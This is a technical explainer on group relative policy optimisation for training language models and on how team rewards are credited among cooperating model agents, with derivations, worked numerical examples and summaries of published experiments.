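# Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and credit assignment among cooperating language models

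## Training several language models on one reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Researchers also apply it to teams of two or more language models, where each model produces part of an answer and the team receives a single score for the whole. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found GRPO to be the default method in most of the multi-agent papers surveyed. The team's score does not show which member helped, and working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

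### How a reward changes a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on everything before it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation, here the prompt, into probabilities over actions, here the possible outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored answer, and the *reward* is the score. The reward can come from a program that runs unit tests or checks a number against a known answer, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

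Training repeats one cycle many times. The policy generates an output, the scorer returns a number, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that this output becomes a little more likely or a little less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, reduces the basic update to a direction multiplied by a score. For a complete output it is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

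Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The probability that the model produces output $y$ given prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is the *baseline*, a reference value for the reward an attempt at this prompt usually gets. The difference $A = R - b$ is the *advantage*. The update makes $y$ more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

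The formula comes from asking how the average reward changes with the weights. Write that average as $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

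The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a modest number of rollouts gives an estimate of it. The estimate doesn't require knowing how the reward depends on the text, so a test suite can serve as the scorer.

This derivation omits the baseline because a baseline only reduces noise. Suppose every answer to some prompt scores between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, each update pushes the sampled answer upward, and only small differences in the size of the push separate good answers from bad ones. Subtracting 9.5 from the scores means the worse answers are pushed downward. The subtraction does not change the average update, provided $b$ does not depend on the particular output, because probabilities sum to one and the baseline therefore contributes $b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),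 the book that contains Lambert's chapter, covers two common sources for the baseline. The first is a *critic*, a learned model that predicts future reward, and the second is the average score of other outputs for the same prompt. GRPO is related to the second approach.

Whether a method uses a critic affects how finely it can assign credit within an output. Methods without a critic generally use one advantage for the whole output. Because the output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, that advantage pushes every token in the same direction, whether the token belongs to the line of code that determines the result or to an unimportant comment above it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method with a critic, estimates a separate value at every token.

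### Three ways to arrange a team

In this literature, an *agent* is a language model acting in one role. Agents can cooperate without joint training by each following a prompt for its role, but training them together can greatly improve their performance. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models on a route-finding task on a 10-by-10 grid. One untrained model solved 5% of the cases, two agents trained separately and then put to work together solved 16%, and two agents trained together solved 96%. The effect was largest on this task. On mathematics and code, the average gains over training a single agent ranged from about 4 to 18 percentage points.

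How much information an agent has about its teammates depends on the layout. In a *parallel* layout, all agents write at once and none reads another's output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this layout to have two 3-billion-parameter coding models write Python together. One wrote a helper function, and the other wrote a main function meant to call it. A script joined the pieces and ran unit tests. Before any training, the pair scored 42.5% on the tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, against 64.8% for a single 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues attributed the shortfall to main functions that relied on incorrect assumptions about what the helper would do.

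In a *sequential* layout, each agent reads the output that came before its own. When Liu and colleagues let the main agent read the helper function first, the test score rose to 56.4%, but generation ran at about half the speed. Zhao and colleagues used a longer sequence for code, in which a coder writes a program while a tester writes unit tests for it. Both revise in later turns until the program and tests agree or the turns run out. The second-turn prompt contains the first-turn program and tests, so each agent's output becomes part of the other's input.

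In the remaining layout, a *lead agent* directs the others. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot in which an orchestrator decides how many sub-agents to create, assigns each of them part of a task to work on in parallel, and combines their results. Zhang gives the published scale as up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. On broad search tasks, the swarm cut waiting time by up to a factor of 4.5 compared with a single agent. Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed, because whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which sub-agents did their jobs.

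Deployed systems tend to mix these patterns. For instance, a lead agent may run several coder–tester pairs in parallel, so the training signal has to pass through all three kinds of dependence.

### Shared and separate weights

Two agents need not be two models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework, supports three arrangements: one model plays every role and only the prompts and inputs differ; groups of related roles share a model; or each role has a model of its own. If $A_i$ is the advantage attached to agent $i$'s output $y_i$, and $x_i$ is the text that agent reads, a fully shared model receives the sum of all the roles' updates,

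$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

whereas separate models each receive only their own term. Sharing gives every role more data to learn from. It also means that a push intended for the tester moves the coder as well, and that an error in one agent's credit spreads to the others.

Which effect is larger depends on how alike the roles are. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, separate policies for coder and tester scored higher than a shared policy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (24.0% against 20.9%). A shared policy scored higher on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench (39.6% against 35.2%), where both agents have to reason about the same problem. Separate policies can become very different. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two agents' models after joint training on the route-finding task,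 accuracy fell from 96% to 6%.

Whether shared or dedicated weights perform better can also change during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares the two for a team of a searcher and an answer generator. The shared version was slightly ahead early on, but the dedicated version overtook it and its lead kept growing.

Part of the disadvantage of sharing weights may come from how the training code averages the loss. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams in which some agents write long solutions and another writes a short verdict or picks the final answer. Their code averaged each output's loss over its own tokens, so a token in a short verdict counted far more than a token in a long solution. On mathematics, the deciding role accounted for well over its proportional share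 of the shared gradient, and the solvers learned slowly. In a voting team of 1.7-billion-parameter models, accuracy peaked at 46.5% with shared weights and 50.9% with separate ones. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the loss by output length, the shared version learned almost as fast as the separate version and reached about the same peak, then declined as the separate version had. They ran each configuration once, so small differences between configurations mean little, but the test does show that a comparison of shared and separate weights can also reflect how heavily the loss counts each role.

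### One reward as a formal problem

Several papers describe such teams as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. A decision process is a series of turns in which agents act, the situation changes and a reward arrives. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one, the actions taken in it and chance. The process is partially observable because no agent observes the whole situation, and decentralised because each agent chooses its action based on its own history of observations and actions. All the agents share one reward function, which scores their actions jointly.

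In Liu and colleagues' version, an observation is a prompt and an action is an entire response. The hidden situation includes outside tools and the user's mental state, and a turn limit ends the episode. A solution is a *joint policy*, one policy per agent, that maximises the expected total reward. Treating each token as an action would leave far fewer possible actions but make episodes much longer. Liu and colleagues chose whole responses partly because rewards for single tokens often carry little information.

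*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) later adds limits on context and response length to this template. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) replaces the numerical score with an annotator's choice of the better of two complete attempts. The template fits teams with a lead agent less well, because a standard Dec-POMDP fixes the set of agents in advance, while a lead agent creates them as it goes. Zhang therefore proposes a version in which the set of agents changes over time and creating or removing an agent counts as an action. Zhang presents this as a way to organise the literature, not as a new theory.

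Liu and colleagues use a small game to show why a designer might give agents a single shared reward instead of rewarding each for its own part. Two agents each choose option 1 or option 2. The team's reward is 10 if both choose 1, 7 if they differ, and 0 if both choose 2. One way to split this reward gives each agent 5 when both choose 1, but when they differ, it gives 6 to the agent that chose option 2 and 1 to the other. Under this split, either agent gains by switching to option 2 when both have chosen option 1, and the stable outcomes are the ones where the team gets 7. If the reward is shared undivided, neither agent gains by leaving the outcome worth 10.

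This is an argument against splitting the reward carelessly, not against all individual rewards. Liu and colleagues give another way to split the reward in the same game that leaves the best outcome stable. Zhao and colleagues also give each agent an individual reward. In their coder–tester loop, this reward combines the team's result with a score for the agent's own work, and the tester's own score is the rate at which a known-correct program passes its tests. This works when someone can write a trustworthy check for each role. Otherwise, only the team reward is available, and it brings the credit problem with it.

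### Which step mattered, and which agent

Credit assignment involves two questions: how much one action contributed to the quality of a whole sequence, and how much one agent contributed to a common task. Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, calls the first temporal credit and the second structural credit.

The temporal question arises even for a model working alone, and it gets harder as responses get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a second survey by the same author, Zhang (2026) puts a response to a school-level mathematics problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 30,000 or more. Tasks that involve tools or web pages can run to over a hundred turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the final answer is wrong and every step shares the blame equally, a bad tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as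 each of the dozens of sound actions after it. Most research has addressed this question. Of the 56 core credit-assignment methods that Zhang catalogued up to July 2026, four were designed for several agents.

In a sequential team the two questions overlap, because one agent writes each turn. They are separate in a parallel team, where ranking the lines of one agent's code by importance does not show whether that agent or its teammate broke the program.

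In a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' coding task, two models with separate weights each write half of a program. Model A writes the function that reads dates from a file, and model B writes the function that sorts and prints them. They work in parallel from separate prompts. The tests run only on the joined program and pass only if both halves are right. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

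Suppose the two models' errors are independent. The table gives the chance of each outcome for an evenly matched pair, in which each model is right half the time, and for an uneven pair, in which A is right 90% of the time and B 20%.

| A's half | B's half | Reward | Even pair | Uneven pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | 25% | 18% |
| right | wrong | 0 | 25% | 72% |
| wrong | right | 0 | 25% | 2% |
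| wrong | wrong | 0 | 25% | 8% |

A reward of 1 means both halves were right. A reward of 0 means A's half, B's half or both were wrong, but doesn't show which. In the even pair, A's half was right in a third of the failed rollouts; in the uneven pair, it was right in 72 of every 82, or 88%. A single failure is therefore weak evidence against A, and it becomes weaker as A gets stronger relative to B.

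In a harder variant of the example, A can pass the dates to B as either text or numbers, and B's function accepts only one of the two. The program can then fail even when each half is correct by its own convention, so neither half can be judged correct any longer without looking at the other.

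## How GRPO turns a group of answers into a learning signal

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO without a critic and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. PPO's critic is usually a second language model about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the critic has to predict it at every token. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some recent work, such as *Le Critique* (2026), returns to learned critics.

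### From four scores to four advantages

For each prompt $x$, the current model generates $G$ answers, $y_1,\dots,y_G$, independently of one another. These answers are the *group*. A scorer gives answer $y_j$ the reward $R_j$. (The letter $j$ numbers answers here, because $i$ stands for an agent.) The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

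$$\bar R=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2},\qquad A_j=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The right answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4}=0.433$. Dividing each difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The four advantages add up to zero, as they do in any group.

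Write $s_j$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y_j$ more likely. Averaging the basic update over the group gives

$$\tfrac14\big[1.73\,s_1-0.58\,(s_2+s_3+s_4)\big]=0.433\,\Big[s_1-\tfrac13(s_2+s_3+s_4)\Big]$$

The model moves towards the right answer and away from the average of the wrong ones. The multiplier is again the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this is true whenever rewards are 0 or 1. If $c$ of the $G$ answers are right, the multiplier is $\sqrt{c(G-c)}/G$, which is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right.

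### The full objective

GRPO gives every token of an answer that answer's advantage. It also limits how far each batch of answers can move the model. The quantity that Shao and colleagues maximise is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_j|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_j\big)-\beta D_{j,t}\Big\}\right]$$

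The expectation is over prompts and over groups of answers. The two sums average over the $G$ answers and over the $|y_j|$ tokens in each. The ratio

$$\rho_{j,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j,t}\mid x,y_{j,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{j,t}\mid x,y_{j,<t})}$$

compares the probability of token $t$ under the model being trained with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model as it was when it generated the answers. At the first update after sampling, the two models are the same and the ratio is 1. The gradient of $\rho_{j,t}A_j$ is then $A_j$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the basic update again. If the program makes several updates from one batch, the ratio moves away from 1.

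The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in the right answer stops being pushed up once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and a token in a wrong answer stops being pushed down once its probability falls to 0.8 times. Taking the minimum keeps the push for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way, such as a token in the right answer whose probability has halved.

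Clipping had almost no effect in the original experiments because Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch. Even with one update, the ratio may not be exactly 1 in a modern system, because generation and training often run on separate software that computes slightly different probabilities from the same weights (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

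The last term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with

$$D_{j,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where both probabilities are those of token $t$ given the text before it. $D_{j,t}$ is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, $D_{j,t}$ is 0.19. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so the penalty on that token is less than 0.01. PPO systems usually subtract the drift penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it separate, so it does not enter the advantages.

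Many later systems for training reasoning models turn the penalty off entirely, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty guards against a learned reward model giving unreliable scores to text unlike its training data, and a program that checks answers against a known solution does not have that weakness.

Shao and colleagues drew questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 answers to each. The trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. When the model made several attempts at each question, reinforcement learning made the majority answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. They concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This is consistent with the update, which can only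 reinforce answers that the model has sampled.

### Groups with equal rewards

If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula for $A_j$ becomes 0 divided by 0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. The group's rewards therefore don't train the model to make any of these answers more or less likely.

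When the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, 32% of groups of four answers provide no learning signal, compared with 10% of groups of eight. If it gets a question right 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight still provide no signal.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with data on how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each one in 64 attempts. On average, 59% of problems would give no signal with groups of four, 44% with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and at those recorded success rates a larger group would make no difference.

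The share of groups with no gradient also changes during training, rising as the model masters more of its prompts or if it gets worse at them. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for groups whose answers all receive the same reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. GRESO uses past rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating any answers. RL-ZVP keeps the equal-reward groups and computes advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick that used simple stand-ins for a language model, DAPO learned fastest, but its resampling required 3.5 times as many samples.

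### Leaving an answer out of its own baseline

A baseline that does not depend on the output is sure to leave the average update unchanged. The group mean comes without that guarantee, because $R_j$ is part of $\bar R$. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, avoids the problem by comparing each answer with the mean of the others:

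$$A_j^{\text{RLOO}}=R_j-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq j}R_k$$

In the example, the other three answers have an average reward of 0 when the right answer is left out, so the right answer's advantage is 1. For each wrong answer, the other three have an average reward of a third, so its advantage is −0.33.

| | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
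| Reward minus mean of the others (RLOO) | 1 | −0.33 |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The RLOO advantages are exactly 4/3 of the ones in the row above them. In general the factor is $G/(G-1)$, so including an answer in its own baseline shrinks the update without turning it. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives this from the average gradient. The other answers are independent of $y_j$, so their rewards act as a proper baseline and contribute nothing on average. The answer's own reward makes up a $1/G$ share of the mean, and subtracting it removes that share of the gradient:

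$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_j-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

With four answers the average update is 75% of its proper size, and with 64 it is over 98%. A higher learning rate makes up the difference. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation also removes the difference, because both shrink by the same proportion. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that RLOO advantages, once standardised, are identical to GRPO's. The practitioners' guide *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) accordingly tells readers to expect only a slightly cleaner run from RLOO.

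Some versions of GRPO are still biased despite this equivalence. When a program limits the token ratios, for instance by clipping, the baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero. Han and Hu show that the group-mean baseline then generally biases the estimate, and that leaving one answer out does not help because it only rescales the same numbers. Score centering, a correction they credit to Marek and Ryabinin, adjusts the gradients instead of the rewards. At each position, the program subtracts the average weighted gradient over all the tokens the model could have chosen.

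A small group also gives a noisy baseline. If the true success rate is 0.25, the mean of four right-or-wrong rewards typically misses it by about 0.22. This error shrinks with the square root of the group size, and Zhou and colleagues prove that, with large enough groups, GRPO performs as well as a method that uses the model's true expected reward. Han and Hu add that even the true mean may not be the best constant to subtract for reducing noise. The constant that minimises noise gives more weight to answers with large gradients, which tend to be long answers, so the mean can be a poor choice when length and reward are correlated.

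### Dividing by length and by standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that removes the divisions by answer length and by standard deviation. Neither division appears when one derives the update from the average reward.

Dividing by length makes each token count for less in a longer answer. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore lowers the probability of tokens in long wrong answers only weakly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, it raises the probability of each token more strongly in the short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. The same kind of averaging made short verdicts outweigh long solutions in the teams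 that Zeng and colleagues trained with shared weights.

In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH questions, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. This affects how to interpret growing answers, which researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason at greater length.

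Dividing by the standard deviation gives prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves relatively more weight than they would get without it. Under GRPO the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma$, whereas without the division it is proportional to $\sigma^2$. A prompt where one answer in eight is right ($\sigma=0.33$) therefore gets a multiplier 66% as large as one where four are right ($\sigma=0.5$) under GRPO, but 44% as large without the division.

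*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same weights and points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate $p$. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO weights a small gain in $p$ by 2 at $p=0.5$ and by about 4.6 at $p=0.05$.

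Dividing by the standard deviation is less clearly harmful than dividing by length. The extra weight it gives hard prompts can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division on other grounds. They show, for a simplified model, that the objective curves less sharply on prompts whose rewards vary little, so larger steps are safe there, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH, normalising per prompt beat the alternatives with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but there was no statistically reliable difference with a 7-billion-parameter one.

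There is thus a stronger case for removing the length division than for removing the standard deviation, which is partly a choice about which prompts should matter. In a team of models, each agent can also have its own mean and standard deviation. *What Broke &amp; Why* recommends starting with plain GRPO and adopting Dr. GRPO's changes if answers grow longer or easy prompts come to dominate.

### The same advantage for every token

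Neither change affects how GRPO divides credit within an answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from the general theory. When the only reward comes at the end, the total reward still to come is $R_j$ from every position in the answer. The baseline estimates the expected reward at the prompt, and the program computes it once per group. Subtracting one from the other gives the same number for every token:

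$$A_{j,t}=R_j-\bar R\quad\text{for every }t$$

In the example, every token of the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, including filler, and every token of a wrong answer gets −0.58, including any sound steps before the mistake.

Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure. More exactly, the credit is *noisy*, meaning that it is wrong for many tokens in any one group but right on average over many groups. *Biased* credit would be wrong even on average. Suppose all four answers open with the same sentence. Ignoring differences in length, its tokens receive one push of 1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel. A sound step that occurs only in one wrong answer gets an undeserved −0.58, and the error evens out only when the same step occurs in other groups. Training therefore needs more samples, especially when the answers are long.

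The same distinction applies to Mishra and colleagues' argument about tasks with several turns and a reward at each. GRPO's advantage for a late turn includes rewards from earlier turns and compares the total with the expected reward at the start, not at that turn. They call the resulting error a bias that can grow with the number of turns. The estimated advantage is biased, but both parts of the error are already fixed when the model chooses its action at that turn, so they act like a baseline, adding noise to the gradient without changing its average.

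GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit when only the final answer is scored, but it can use finer rewards where they exist. Shao and colleagues tested a version in which a second model scored each reasoning step. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it. This version did better than the one with a single final score in their tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

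Mishra and colleagues also measured how varied the resulting gradients are. They trained Nvidia's Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight, using three random seeds for each. Every 50 steps, they stacked the gradient contributions of a group's answers, taken from selected layers, into a matrix with one row per answer. They computed the matrix's effective rank, $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, where the $\lambda_k$ are its singular values. The effective rank indicates how many independent directions carry substantial weight, and it stayed at about 2 for all three group sizes.

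This result is uninformative for groups of two, because a matrix with two rows cannot have a rank above 2. For groups of four and eight, it shows that the answers' contributions overlapped heavily in this model on this dataset. It does not show that uniform token credit caused the overlap, because Mishra and colleagues ran no comparison with token-level credit. As an explanation, they offer only the hypothesis that answers to one prompt share much of their structure.

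Unequal advantages also lower the effective rank. If one answer in eight is right, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven each have −0.38. Even if the eight gradients had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, the effective rank would be $(2.65+7\times0.38)^2/(2.65^2+7\times0.38^2)$, or 3.5. Extra answers can still help when the rank is low. Larger groups learned faster in the same experiment, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to a better estimate of the direction from wrong answers to right ones.

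### The assumption behind the comparison

All of these results depend on how the group is sampled. In their definition of RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues require the answers to be independent samples from one policy, given one prompt. The model weights and the difficulty of the question are then the same for every answer, and subtracting the mean removes the effect of difficulty. If the scorer is a fixed program that uses only the answer, the rewards can differ only because the model chose different tokens. A reward above the mean is therefore evidence about those choices, though it does not show which of them mattered.

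This no longer follows when a second model is involved. In the date-sorting program from the previous section, model A could write the same function in all four rollouts while model B got its half right only once. The rewards would again be 1, 0, 0, 0, but A would have caused none of the difference.

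## Giving every agent the same advantage

The simplest way to apply GRPO to a team is to treat the team's combined output as a single answer. Liu and colleagues do this in multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), which they used to train their pairs of writing and coding models. The team attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a single score, and every agent learns from that score regardless of its contribution.

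### How MAGRPO works

Each agent $i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$ and its own prompt $x_i$. For a task with one turn, training goes as follows:

1. Every agent writes $G$ outputs to its prompt without reading the other agents' work.
2. The training program joins the agents' first outputs into one joint answer, their second outputs into another, and so on. Two agents with four outputs each therefore make four joint answers, not sixteen.
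3. The scorer gives joint answer $j$ a reward $R_j$.
4. The program subtracts the group's mean reward to get the advantage, $A_j=R_j-\bar R$.
5. The program updates every agent with the same advantages:

$$\Delta\theta_i=\alpha\,\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(y_{i,j}\mid x_i)$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s output in rollout $j$. The outputs and gradients differ from agent to agent, but $A_j$ does not.

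If the task has several turns, each of the $G$ rollouts continues as its own conversation. The advantage at a turn uses the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, again minus the group's mean.

MAGRPO leaves out much of GRPO. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the length of the output. For simplicity, Liu and colleagues also dropped the token ratios, and therefore the clipping. They set the drift penalty to zero so that the agents could move further from their starting point, although their settings for the writing experiments list a coefficient of 0.02.

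Other versions of the method keep more of the original GRPO. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, trains on groups of eight complete team rollouts, normalises the rewards within each group and keeps a drift penalty. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses MAGRPO as a baseline for a coder–tester team and for a mathematics team in which one agent reasons and another uses tools.

### Why the shared advantage is right on average

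All the agents receive the same advantage, which depends partly on what their teammates did, so an agent that does good work often gets a negative advantage. In the uneven pair of programmers, where model A is right 90% of the time and model B 20%, A writes a correct half but the program still fails in 72% of all rollouts. A natural objection is that a shared advantage therefore gives each agent the wrong gradient.

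A's gradient can still be right, because it averages over many rollouts. If the agents sample independently, B is as likely to fail when A does its half well as when A does it badly. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000) that agents that each follow their own gradient on the shared reward make exactly the same updates as a central program training them all together.

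The proof takes one line. The probability of a joint answer is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only one term in the sum depends on agent $i$'s weights, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k(y_k\mid x_k)=\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The gradient of the team's average reward $J$ with respect to agent $i$'s weights is therefore

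$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

This is the basic update using the whole team reward $R$. The derivation does not require splitting $R$ into individual shares. The derivation also holds when B reads A's output before writing, because the probability of the pair of outputs is still a product of one term for A and one for B. If the agents share weights, the sum of their updates is the correct gradient for the shared model.

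As with a single model, subtracting the group mean changes the size of the average update but not its direction. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) accordingly describes MAGRPO as Peshkin and colleagues' decentralised policy gradient with a group baseline. Amato, who co-wrote the MAGRPO paper, calls the method's estimates unbiased but high in variance.

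To see what the average contains, write $q_i(y_i)$ for the average team reward when agent $i$ produces $y_i$ and its teammates behave as they currently do. Averaging over the teammates replaces $R$ with $q_i(y_i)$ in the gradient. In the uneven pair, a right half from A leads to success 20% of the time, because that is how often B is right, while a right half from B leads to success 90% of the time. A wrong half from either never does. The team's average reward is 0.18, so the average advantages are:

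| | Right half | Wrong half |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (right 90% of the time) | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Model B (right 20% of the time) | +0.72 | −0.18 |

Both models receive the same advantage in every rollout, but the difference in average advantage between rollouts where a model is right and those where it is wrong is 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B. These differences match how much the team gains from improving each model. Raising A's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the team's success rate, and raising B's by the same amount adds 0.9.

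Teammates change during training, so each agent may be adapting to behaviour that is about to disappear. This is a serious problem for some methods. Amato notes that it can prevent independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns a table or network of action values and treats its teammates as part of the environment, from ever converging. Policy gradients are less affected because the agents' simultaneous updates together make up one step on one objective. Under mild assumptions, they converge to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. However, the agents must learn at the same time from the same rollouts, and a local optimum can be much worse than the best joint policy.

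Peshkin and colleagues' theorem covers learning separately but not acting separately. In their example, one agent chooses the drink for a meal and the other chooses the food. If the ideal diet is milk with cereal nine times out of ten and vodka with pickles the rest of the time, a central controller can follow it, but two agents that choose randomly and independently will sometimes serve vodka with cereal, however well they are trained.

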